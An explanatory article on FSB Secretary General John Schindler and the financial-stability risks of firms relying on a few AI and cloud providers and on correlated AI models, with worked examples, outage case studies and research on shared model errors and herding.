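# John Schindler on third-party concentration and correlated AI models as systemic risk

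## John Schindler, the Financial Stability Board and what he has said about AI

John Schindler, an economist, has been Secretary General of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) since February 2023. The FSB is an international body in Basel, Switzerland, that monitors the global financial system for the G20 group of large economies and makes non-binding recommendations to its members. In recent years it has also worked on artificial intelligence. Banks, insurers and investment funds increasingly get AI models, and the computing power behind them, from a small number of outside companies. A breakdown at one supplier could halt many financial firms at once, and firms that rely on similar models could make the same mistake, or the same trade, at the same moment.

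Either would be a case of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads or strikes widely enough to stop the financial system from providing services the economy needs, such as payments, safe savings, loans and insurance. A bank that collapses under bad loans does not threaten these services if its customers can move to another bank and nobody else loses much. But the trouble spreads if the bank owed money to other banks that now cannot pay their own debts, or if savers elsewhere take fright and withdraw their deposits. Trouble can also strike many banks at once without spreading. If forty banks run their payments on the same software and it fails, payments stop at all forty. Most of the worries about AI involve trouble that starts this way, which is difficult for supervisors because inspecting the forty banks one at a time may reveal nothing wrong with any of them.

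### What the FSB can and cannot require

The G20 leaders created the FSB in 2009, during the global financial crisis, by enlarging a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999. Under its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), its tasks are to assess vulnerabilities in the global financial system, coordinate national authorities and the bodies that write international standards, and promote adoption of the policies they agree on. It is meant to do this from a "macroprudential" perspective, which means looking at the system as a whole and not only at the health of each firm.

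The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, together with institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules for banks. According to its *Organisational Structure and Governance* page, only the Plenary, where every member is represented, can make decisions, and it does so by consensus. A member that objects strongly enough can therefore probably block or weaken a recommendation.

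Jurisdictions that join the FSB commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer reviews, but the members did not intend its charter to create legal rights or obligations (Article 23). The FSB cannot fine a country that ignores it, inspect a bank, or order a cloud company to open its data centres to supervisors. Such inspections and orders have to come from a national authority, under national law. With AI suppliers there are more steps, and a recommendation can lose force at each one. After the FSB makes a recommendation, a national regulator may turn it into a rule for banks, and each bank then has to secure its supplier's compliance by contract, unless the country has given its regulators power over the supplier itself.

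The FSB relies instead on publicity and peer pressure. Its reviewers examine a member's rules and publish what they think is missing, as they did in a review of Türkiye's crypto-asset regulation that appears on the FSB's *Financial Innovation* page. Schindler defended this approach in a July 2026 speech, *Multilateralism, Utopia, and the Financial Stability Board*. He argued that financial business moves to the places with the lowest standards when rules differ too much, so open economies have reason to agree on common rules even though nobody can force them to. As a sign that members still cooperate, he pointed to 29 jurisdictions that had volunteered to draw up plans for improving cross-border payments.

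Drawing up a plan takes little effort and is weak evidence that a government will impose costs on its own banks. Schindler conceded that the consensus among members had shifted in recent years, perhaps further or faster than before, though he denied that cooperation had collapsed. His argument about weak links also applies better to banks and funds, which can move their business abroad, than to AI suppliers. For suppliers, the stronger reason to coordinate is that the same few companies serve firms in many countries, while each regulator sees only the firms in its own country.

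### The Secretary General and the Chair

Schindler came to the FSB from the US Federal Reserve Board, where he had worked for more than 20 years, most recently as a senior associate director in the division of financial stability. He went on secondment to the US Treasury as chief international economist during the global financial crisis, and worked in the FSB's Secretariat in 2015 and 2016, according to the FSB's *John Schindler* page. He holds a doctorate in economics from the University of Pennsylvania. When the FSB announced his appointment in November 2022, in *FSB announces new Secretary General*, it described him as already closely involved in its work.

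Under the FSB's charter, Schindler, as Secretary General, directs the Secretariat and acts on the Chair's instructions. The Chair is the "principal spokesperson" and represents the FSB externally. Schindler's title can mislead because at the United Nations the Secretary-General is the organisation's public face. The Plenary appoints the Chair for three years and the Secretary General for five. The Secretariat has 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities. The Chair usually has another job, and the present one, Andrew Bailey, is Governor of the Bank of England.

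Some of the FSB's most prominent warnings have come in letters to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, which the Chair signs. Klaas Knot, a Dutch central banker, was Chair until the middle of 2025. The Financial Stability Board's *Speeches and Statements* list shows Knot speaking as Chair in Madrid on 12 June 2025 and Bailey writing to the G20 as the new Chair that July. In his letter of August 2026, Bailey warned of the risks of frontier AI models (the most capable ones), above all for cyber security (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also signed the letter of October 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. The Secretariat supports the Chair's work, but that does not make the letters Schindler's.

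Schindler's speeches do not have the standing of an FSB report. The Plenary adopts reports, so the members have at least acquiesced to them. The speeches carry a disclaimer that the views are his own and do not necessarily reflect those of the FSB or its members. They are good evidence of what the FSB's most senior official thinks is worth saying in public, but weaker evidence of what the members would agree to do.

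### The remarks of July 2023

His fullest statement on dependence on outside suppliers came five months into the job, on 14 July 2023, when he opened a side event that the Reserve Bank of India had organised at a G20 meeting in Gandhinagar, India. His remarks, *Policy issues concerning BigTech and FinTech, including the Third-Party Risk Management Framework*, dealt with third-party providers, which are outside companies that supply a financial firm with a service such as cloud computing or an AI model.

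Schindler began by saying that technology companies had brought lower prices and greater efficiency to finance, and in many cases had helped people whom traditional firms served badly. Outside technology, he said, had also let financial firms switch to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. He mentioned AI only once, when he said that firms were increasingly turning to outside suppliers to benefit from advances in big data, AI and machine learning. This was one of several reasons he gave for why firms used outside suppliers, and he did not describe AI as especially dangerous. He did say that the new technologies in general had brought risks that firms needed to manage, and that regulators might have to revise their approach in some cases.

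Schindler's remarks about the small number of suppliers concerned cloud computing. He recalled that the FSB had published a report in 2019 on the risks to financial stability from the scale of cloud services and from "the small number of globally dominant players" that provide them. He did not name any company or argue that AI would make the dependence worse, though readers could easily infer the latter now because AI models generally run in the same companies' data centres.

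The FSB had followed the 2019 report with a survey of its member jurisdictions, and Schindler listed three problems that it brought up:

- Financial firms and their supervisors faced constraints on their rights to get access to third parties, to audit them and to obtain information from them.
- Firms had to manage subcontractors and supply chains, that is, the suppliers of their suppliers.
- Systemic risk might arise from concentration, the dependence of many firms on the same provider or on very few.

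A single bank can at least work on problems of access and subcontracting, by bargaining for the right to inspect a supplier or insisting on knowing whose computers the supplier uses. Concentration is harder to address because it is a property of the whole market. Even if each bank has picked the best and safest provider available, the system may be more fragile because they all picked the same one. Schindler spoke only of the "possibility" of systemic risk, and gave no figure for how likely a failure was or how much damage it would do. The survey was several years old by then. It came before a discussion paper of November 2020, and so before banks were thinking of running their business on chatbots and the models behind them.

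That discussion paper led to the FSB's toolkit on third-party risk, which gives guidance to firms and regulators. The FSB published a draft for comment a few weeks before Schindler spoke and the final version in December 2023. Schindler said the toolkit had three aims. The first was to make outsourcing rules less fragmented across countries and across parts of the financial sector. The second was to strengthen firms' ability to manage the risks from their suppliers "and, by extension, the resilience of the financial system as a whole". The third was to make it easier for regulators, financial firms and providers to coordinate, which might also lower the cost of compliance.

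These aims do not include reducing concentration. The phrase "by extension" rests on the assumption that the system will be sound if each firm manages its own suppliers well. That is a fair assumption for many kinds of risk, but it is least safe for concentration, because sensible choices by each firm can leave them all dependent on the same suppliers. Schindler added that the work paid particular attention to disruptions of critical services, meaning those whose loss could seriously harm a firm's essential operations or, in some instances, financial stability. He therefore addressed the system-wide danger, but as something for firms and regulators to withstand, and did not propose breaking up the concentration.

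### AI in his later speeches

After Gandhinagar, AI mostly disappears from public descriptions of what Schindler talks about. His page on the FSB's website lists ten speeches and interviews, from a keynote in Oxford in 2023 to the speech on multilateralism in July 2026, with a line or two on the subject of each. Six are about nonbanks, the funds and other firms that lend and invest without being banks. The other four are about the international financial architecture, the outlook for insurers, planning for the failure of financial firms, and multilateralism. None of the ten descriptions mentions AI. They show roughly where most of his attention has gone, though a speech can touch on a subject that its summary leaves out, as at least two of these do.

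The FSB has tended to have people other than Schindler speak about AI. When it held a round table on AI in finance with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2024, the OECD's *AI in Finance Roundtable Agenda* (2024) listed Nellie Liang as the keynote speaker. Liang was a US Treasury official who chaired the FSB committee that assesses vulnerabilities. When the FSB asked for comments in 2026 on draft sound practices for firms adopting AI, the opening remarks came from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who chairs another FSB committee. The Financial Stability Board's *Speeches* list includes these remarks alongside Schindler's own talks. In autumn 2025, the FSB's newsletter led with a heading on AI and related vulnerabilities, but the event it announced for Schindler was a panel on crypto regulation at Hong Kong Fintech Week,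 according to Mondo Visione's *Stability Matters* (2025). This pattern may mean little, because committee chairs naturally present their committees' work and a Secretary General speaks where people invite him.

Schindler's speech to European insurers in May 2026, *Building resilience in an uncertain world*, covered the war in Iran, high asset prices, government debt and climate risk. He also spent some time on private credit, the loans that funds and other nonbanks negotiate directly with medium-sized companies, a market he put at $1.5 to 2 trillion at the end of 2024. He mentioned AI once, as an example of an emerging industry that borrows this money to grow. This borrowing poses a different risk to financial stability from third-party concentration or correlated AI models, because if AI companies could not repay, their lenders would lose money whether or not any bank used AI.

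Schindler said more about AI in a speech on multilateralism, which he gave on 28 July 2026 at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The event was billed as *Financial Stability Board's John Schindler on the prognosis for multilateralism* and included a discussion after the speech. The speech has one paragraph on AI and mentions it in passing twice elsewhere. Schindler told the audience about the draft sound practices and said that AI could transform financial services through innovation, efficiency and better risk management. He said its adoption also raised challenges that cross borders, such as transparency, accountability, resilience and the secure use of data, and that FSB members had made the subject a priority.

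In the paragraph, Schindler uses AI to support his argument about cooperation, as a problem that no country can handle alone. He doesn't mention how few suppliers there are or firms acting alike. "Resilience" could be stretched to cover the failure of a shared provider, and in FSB usage it often does, but Schindler did not say so.

Two later appearances came closer to the subject, judging by their titles. In the autumn of 2026 he spoke at RiskLive Asia, a risk-management conference, on "Innovation and resilience: managing the risks of a changing financial system". The FSB's website repeats its summary of the July speech word for word under that title, so the summary doesn't show what he said there. On 30 November the trade publication Risk.net ran an interview with him (Wood, 2026), in *Q&A*, on several G20 reports about AI, stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value) and modernising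 rulebooks.

### Who gave "Mind the speed"

*Mind the speed*, a speech on the FSB's website from a forum in Tokyo on 4 March 2025, argues that AI could cause herding, in which many market participants take the same position at the same time. The speech is easy to mistake for Schindler's because a disclaimer above the text says the views are those of the speaker "in his role as FSB Secretary General".

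The speaker was Martin Moloney, Schindler's deputy. The FSB lists the speech under his name, and the forum's organiser published it as *Keynote by Martin Moloney, Deputy Secretary General, FSB*. The same phrase about the Secretary General appears above Schindler's speech to the insurers, where it is correct, so somebody most likely reused a standard disclaimer without changing the job title.

It was Moloney who argued that AI may lead a larger share of the market to adjust portfolios in similar ways at the same time, which would make prices swing more widely. Schindler did not make this argument in his remarks of July 2023, May 2026 or July 2026. He came nearest in the speech to insurers, when he recalled the 2022 crisis in British government bonds, which was driven mainly by pension funds and the investment strategies they used. Under stress, he explained, investors can face sudden demands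 for collateral, the cash or securities that back their positions, and have to sell assets just when the market is most fragile. Investors who normally steady the market by buying then add to the fall. In that account many firms sell together because of demands for collateral, which would happen even if none of them used AI.

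## How reliance on a few AI and cloud providers can make many firms fail together

A supplier's breakdown endangers the financial system only if several things go wrong in a row. Suppose twenty banks buy the same AI service to screen payments for fraud. At first, each bank runs it alongside its older software and human reviewers. The service works well, so the banks retire the old software and move most of the reviewers to other jobs. Now no payment leaves until the service has cleared it. Then a faulty update or an attack stops the service. Within the same hour, all twenty banks must choose between holding their customers' payments and sending them unchecked. The service has become a common point of failure, a shared component whose breakdown disrupts many firms at once.

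What happens next depends on substitutability, or how easily and quickly a firm can replace a provider or bring its service in-house. To switch to a rival model, a bank has to agree a contract, connect the model to its systems and test it on its cases, because a different model will flag different payments. That could take months. A bank that did this work in advance is better off, but its plan probably assumes that no other bank will be switching at the same time. If twenty banks turn to the same rival at once, it may not have enough computing power for all of them.

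An afternoon without payments is a nuisance, but after several days, companies waiting for money cannot pay wages, banks waiting for money from other banks run short of cash, and trouble that began as a technical fault starts to spread from firm to firm. Little happens if the banks can screen payments by hand for a week, or if they used the AI only to draft emails. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) makes the general point that critical services, concentration and poor substitutability do not necessarily pose a systemic risk individually, but could when they interact during a failure.

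### Are a few large providers safer than many small ones?

The usual defence of the big technology companies is that they run computers better than banks do and can spend far more on security and spare data centres than a medium-sized bank could. The FSB largely accepted this in its 2019 report on cloud services, despite the concern about dominant providers that Schindler recalled in Gandhinagar. It thought cloud providers might make individual firms considerably more resilient, and it saw no immediate risk to financial stability.

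Simple arithmetic shows how far this defence goes. If twenty banks each use a separate provider, and each provider has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, then on average 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 banks fail each year. A failure here is an outage long enough to stop a bank's essential operations, even if the bank doesn't go bust. If all twenty share one provider with the same 1% risk, the average is still 0.2, but all twenty fail together. In a third case, the shared provider is five times as reliable.

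| Arrangement | Average bank failures a year | Chance that at least one bank fails | Chance that all twenty fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate providers, 1% risk each | 0.2 | 18% | Practically zero (1 in 10^40) |
| One shared provider, 1% risk | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| One shared provider, 0.2% risk | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When banks use separate providers, at least one bank fails fairly often, but the chance that five or more fail in the same year is only about one in a million. Sharing a safer provider cuts the average number of failures by four-fifths but leaves a 1-in-500 chance each year that every bank fails at once.

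Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows as more banks stop. If losing one bank does harm H, the expected harm with separate providers is about 0.2H a year, because nearly all failures happen one at a time. With the safer shared provider, the expected harm a year is 0.002 times the harm from losing all twenty. The two are equal if losing all twenty does 100 times as much harm as losing one, or five times as much per bank.

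The harm from a two-hour outage probably does not reach that level, because customers of all twenty banks can just wait. If one bank stops for a week, its customers can be paid through another bank or use another card, but if all twenty stop, they have no such alternative. The defence of large providers is therefore good for short outages and much weaker for long ones. Each bank will still find it convincing, because moving to the safer provider cuts its own risk from 1% to 0.2% whatever the other nineteen do.

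However, the FSB warned that a firm with too many providers may end up with systems too complex to manage well. A compromise would be to have four providers, each as reliable as the single one and each serving five banks. The average number of failures would stay at 0.04. A joint failure of all twenty banks would be almost impossible if the four providers had nothing in common, but AI providers usually have a good deal in common.

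### The layers beneath an AI application

The FSB's report divides the supply chain of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, into five layers:

- **Chips.** Training and running large models takes specialised processors from companies such as Nvidia and AMD. The FSB considers this the most concentrated layer.
- **Cloud computing.** Most firms rent the computers that run the models. The FSB's examples of providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba.
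- **Training data.** Companies with many users collect more data, which improves their services and attracts more users.
- **Foundation models.** These are large pre-trained models on which many different applications are built, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Few companies can afford to train a leading one.
- **Applications.** These are the products that a bank's staff or customers actually use, such as a chatbot or a tool for reading contracts.

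An outage in cloud computing or foundation models is more likely to stop twenty banks overnight than a failure at a chip maker or data supplier, even though cloud computing and foundation models are not the most concentrated layer. A bank generally uses these services live, over a connection, and notices within seconds when they go down. If a chip maker shuts its factories, the chips already in data centres keep working, and a shortage develops slowly. A model that has finished its training also keeps running if a data supplier disappears.

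Two firms with different AI vendors can still depend on the same cloud. One bank might buy a customer-service assistant from one start-up while another buys a contract reader from a different start-up, and the products might use different foundation models. If both models run in the same group of data centres, a fault there stops both products. Neither bank has a contract with the cloud company, and both may be unaware that it is involved. Regulators call a supplier of a supplier an "nth party". *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, found that institutions can face shared risks even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

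If the twenty separate providers all run on a single cloud with a 0.2% chance of failure, each bank still has the 1% risk from its own small provider, plus a 0.2% risk of stopping at the same time as every other bank. The banks appear diversified because they use different providers, even though they all depend on the same cloud.

Customers find it harder to leave a provider that sells several layers together, an arrangement called vertical integration. All four cloud companies the FSB gives as examples also develop AI models, either themselves or through a parent company. The FSB noted that providers bundle their services, tune models to their own infrastructure, and may set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using competitors' services. A bank may keep its records in a company's cloud, search them with that company's model, and build automated workflows with its tools.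 If the bank wants to replace only the model, it may have to rebuild the workflows and pay to move the records. One company's failure can also disable several layers at once, including those the bank was relying on as a backup.

Open-weight models can reduce a bank's dependence on AI developers. Their developers publish the learned parameters, so a bank can download such a model and run it on its own machines, where no outside company can switch it off. The FSB found that 6 of the 25 top-ranked models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open licences in July 2025, but it judged that proprietary models generally performed better and had more users. A bank that runs an open model in a rented data centre, as many would because they lack chips and staff, still depends on the cloud provider.

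### How far financial firms depend on these providers

The best public figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed firms about AI four times. Drawing on their 2024 survey, the FSB reported in October 2025 that third parties had implemented 33% of AI use cases, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18%. The top three data providers made up 33% of the data providers named, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The model and data figures count how often firms named a provider, so they don't measure how much firms rely on it or how much losing it would disrupt them.

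The FSB was fairly reassuring about how much firms depend on these services. It found that they were adopting generative AI cautiously, with "apparently limited use for critical functions and critical operations so far". UK firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI systems, and 12% of their uses of foundation models, as highly material (highly important to the business). A month later, Sibel Oezcan of the FSB's Secretariat told a seminar in Helsinki that most use was for internal back-office work and that customer-facing use was growing, according to her slides, *AI and Financial Stability* (2025).

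That reassurance is now old, since the FSB repeated it from its own November 2024 report and the UK ratings are also from 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in the Bank of England's fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), third parties supplied 53% of firms' high-materiality AI systems, the ones firms consider most important. This figure is not comparable with the 16%, which was the share of third-party systems that firms considered highly material.

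The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), gave more of the results, citing the *Financial Times*. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. A firm that doesn't fully understand a system will struggle to plan a replacement for it. About 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but just 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, so a person could still step in at most firms. The results were self-reported, and about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire.

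Surveys elsewhere also suggest that use is wide and suppliers are few:

- **Worldwide.** OpenAI's models were in use at 76% of industry respondents, Google's at 57%, Anthropic's at 35% and DeepSeek's at 15%, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The top three cloud providers served more than 80%.
- **Japan.** More than 90% of financial institutions used generative AI, and most told the Bank of Japan that it was usable but needed improvement, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026).
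- **Switzerland.** Over 90% of the institutions that used AI in 2024 were using chatbots from AI companies, and many smaller ones relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI applications, the FSB reported.

The four Cambridge percentages add up to 183, so many firms must use more than one developer's models. This is mildly reassuring, because a firm with two models may be able to shift work from one to the other. It helps less if both run on the same cloud, or if the firm uses each for a different job and has never tested the swap. The percentages also don't show how much each firm depends on the models. A bank where staff ask a chatbot to summarise documents counts as a user, but could lose the chatbot for a month without any customer noticing. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace a provider, so authorities know least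 about the step in the chain that determines how long an outage lasts.

### Two outages

Two recent failures show what happens when a shared supplier breaks down. AI caused neither, but both involved the kind of supplier that AI services depend on.

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. The computers crashed and could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took some organisations days. Customers of several banks, including Capitec in South Africa, lost access to apps or card payments for some hours. Traders at some large banks could not log in, and the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements was down for part of the day. The main stock exchanges kept trading.

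Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It still disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day, because the supplier's customers were large organisations and its software ran deep in their operating systems. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to whether it could make many firms fail together.

On 20 October 2025 an automated system at AWS data centres in northern Virginia deleted the internet address of a widely used database service. Other programs could not find the database, and AWS services that relied on it also failed. Amazon took about fifteen hours to restore everything, although many customers recovered sooner. The outage disrupted the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. In the UK, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same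 group, could not reach their accounts.

Both outages fit most of the chain. Firms had bought the same service and built it into their daily operations, so they stopped together when it failed and could not quickly replace it. Neither outage threatened financial stability. The disruption lasted hours for most customers, the main markets and payments between banks continued, and nobody had reason to doubt that their money was still there.

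The two outages came fifteen months apart, so short failures of widely shared suppliers are far more common than once in 500 years. The 0.2% in the calculation is plausible only for failures long enough to do serious damage, and none of those has happened. That is encouraging, but both outages were accidents that engineers could repair within days, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if an attacker tried to prevent the repair.

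### Frontier AI and attacks on shared providers

Such attacks were Bailey's main worry about frontier AI in his August 2026 letter to the G20. He thought frontier AI might be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". This could undermine confidence across the whole market, he wrote, especially because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

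Breaking into a well-defended system used to take skilled people weeks or months, so attackers had to choose their targets. Vasques (2026) explained in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* that the newest models can find and exploit flaws in complex systems, and gave the example of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from general release. If attacks take less time and skill, attackers can try many more of them. A flaw in a shared provider's software is the most useful to them because it may give them access to every firm that uses it. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey told firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

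The 0.2% figure for the twenty banks is based on failures happening by chance, but an attacker can choose the target and wait for a day when markets are already under strain. Concentration makes a joint failure more likely, but firms that avoid the big providers are still at risk. Even twenty separate providers may all use the same free software library, and a flaw in it would expose them all.

Defending against such attacks also carries risk. Bailey expected "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching", and warned of operational problems if firms' testing and recovery could not keep up. A faulty security update caused the CrowdStrike failure, and suppliers may cause more accidents of that kind if they have to send out more updates with less time to test them.

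Recovery could also take far longer than it did after the 2024 and 2025 outages. Bailey asked firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. Martin compared this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite financial institutions' data. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might start a bank run, which neither outage came close to causing.

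Bailey also warned that AI companies and the major cloud companies increasingly invest in one another, which could spread shocks across markets and borders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). He was concerned about falling share prices, but these investments could also disrupt service. A supplier that runs out of money can stop serving its customers, and if AI and cloud companies own parts of each other, two suppliers that a bank regards as alternatives might get into financial difficulty at the same time.

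It was less clear how much of this had already happened. At the start of September 2026, Martin wrote that companies such as Microsoft were issuing noticeably more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. That was only a few months after Mythos was announced, too early to tell much about later attacks. Bailey himself wrote that frontier AI offered significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence. Large providers can probably make the most of these opportunities, because they have the staff and computing power to search their own software for flaws before attackers do. That would give each bank more reason to choose a large provider, and leave more banks depending on the same few companies.

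## How similar AI models can make many firms act alike

Firms can also get into trouble together while every system is working normally. Suppose twenty funds use AI models to value a company's bonds. The company publishes its accounts, and all twenty models misread a confusing passage about its pension scheme in the same way. They value the bonds at 80, when they are worth 95. The funds all try to sell that afternoon, but there are few buyers, and the price drops to 70. Other investors who had borrowed against the bonds have to find more collateral, so they sell too.

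Unlike an outage, this gives the funds no sign that anything is wrong. Each fund sees that the model read the accounts and that the trade followed from its answer, and the falling price even seems to confirm that the model was right.

Models are correlated when they tend to give the same answers, and make the same mistakes, on the same inputs. This can happen because developers train their foundation models on much of the same web text, with similar methods, and because funds choose from a handful of leading models and give them the same news and company accounts. Similar answers lead to similar trades only if the funds act on them. If the funds sell, how far prices fall depends on how many other traders are willing to buy.

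In lending, the damage is slower. If twenty banks' models all underestimate the same risk, the banks lend too much to the same kind of borrower and take their losses together, perhaps years later. If the models overestimate it, some creditworthy borrowers cannot get a loan anywhere.

### Copying others and responding alike

Herding can mean two things. A trader may copy others who are selling, even though her own information favors buying. Or traders may ignore one another and still sell together because they all read the same signal in the same way, as the twenty funds did.

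Copying other traders and responding alike both push the price down. Copying can begin with one or two trades, but traders have to see what others are doing. Responding alike requires only a common signal and a common way of reading it, so it can happen among firms that keep their trades secret. It can also lead to copying, if people without AI see the price fall and join the selling.

### The FSB's argument in November 2024

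The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is mostly about firms responding alike, and it gives four reasons why they might end up with the same models and data. Firms may copy one another's choice of model. A model may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users. Only a few models may be good enough. And developers may not disclose their training data, so firms can rely on the same sources without knowing it. Customising a model only partly solves this, because firms that start from the same foundation model still have much in common.

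The report argues that correlated models could make prices more volatile, worsen shortages of buyers in a downturn and make flash crashes more likely. In lending and insurance, a shock could hit the whole group of firms that use the same models and data "as if it were a single institution". Automation could speed this up. For example, companies increasingly use software to manage their cash, and that software could move deposits out of a bank as soon as bad news appears. Switching off automated systems is meant as a safety measure, but it could also do harm if many firms did it at the same moment.

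The FSB described nearly all of this as possible and did not estimate how likely it was. It expected little effect on markets if firms used language models mainly to draft documents and find information. It also thought AI might make markets more diverse by helping firms build distinct strategies.

Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, made a similar point on a conference panel, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He said that two funds with the same algorithm could reach different conclusions if they fed it different data, and that a single online marketplace offered more than 4,000 data sets. He added that he had not researched the question. His argument is stronger for funds that pay for unusual data than for funds that all read the same accounts.

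### Why more firms may not help

A market with many independent firms has some protection against mistakes, because one firm's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Correlation weakens this protection. Suppose n firms each make an error with variance s² (a measure of how large their errors typically are), and the correlation between any two firms' errors is r. The sum of the errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

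s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as firms are added, but the first does not. The table gives the result as a multiple of s².

| Number of firms | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If each fund's valuation is typically off by 10, the average of twenty independent valuations is typically off by about 2. If the funds' errors are correlated at r = 0.6, the average is typically off by about 8, and increasing the number of funds to 1,000 would hardly change that.

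A better model can make each firm much more accurate while barely improving the accuracy of the market as a whole. Suppose a new model halves the variance of each firm's error, but so many firms adopt it that r rises from 0.3 to 0.6. For twenty firms, the variance of the average error falls only from 0.34s² to 0.31s², where s² is the old variance of each firm's error.

The formula describes errors of judgement, but other factors determine whether those errors cause a crash. A fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell after a small loss that a fund with no debt could wait out. The formula counts all firms equally, although one very large fund can matter more than the other nineteen. It also leaves out managers who overrule the model and traders who buy when the model's users sell. An investor who knows that the bonds are worth 95 will buy them at 80, and enough such investors would stop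 the fall.

It also holds r fixed, but the danger would be greatest if models agreed more in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment had yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models on 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. Among the 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

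The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used as r in the formula. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people might choose it too.

A third test comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of the scores with their own ratings. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, even for models from different companies. This probably overestimates r, because any mistake in the researchers' ratings counts as an error that all the models share.

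In all three tests, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which resembles lending in that an applicant can try several firms. If twenty firms rank applicants independently and each interviews the top quarter, about 0.3% of applicants get no interview. When the firms used a mix of language models, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, but even with a mix of models, the firms' decisions were clearly not independent.

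In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in trading. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was correlated across models (r of roughly 0.5), and more strongly so for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Seven models is a small sample for finding a trend, and what remained could include sensible reactions to other information as well as error. Still, both studies suggest that choosing a different developer gives a firm less diversity than it might expect.

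### Do AI traders herd?

In at least one experiment, AI agents copied other traders less than people did. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 study in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset. They replaced the professionals with agents running on four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each trader could see what earlier traders had done and got a private hint about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time.

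In one version, the traders knew the asset's value had changed to either 0 or 100. In the other, the value might have stayed at 50, and the price reacted so slowly to trades that copying was sometimes profitable.

| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Change certain: followed their own hint | 46% | 61% |
| Change certain: made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| Change uncertain: followed their own hint | 51% | 97% |
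| Change uncertain: made the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

Even the 9% were not copying, because those agents traded against the crowd. But the agents' written explanations show that they avoided herding partly because most of them mistakenly ignored the useful information in earlier trades. After Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying would be profitable, the agents copied in 47% of decisions in the uncertain version. A firm that tuned its agents for profit might therefore get more herding, although no real firm would know so exactly when copying is profitable.

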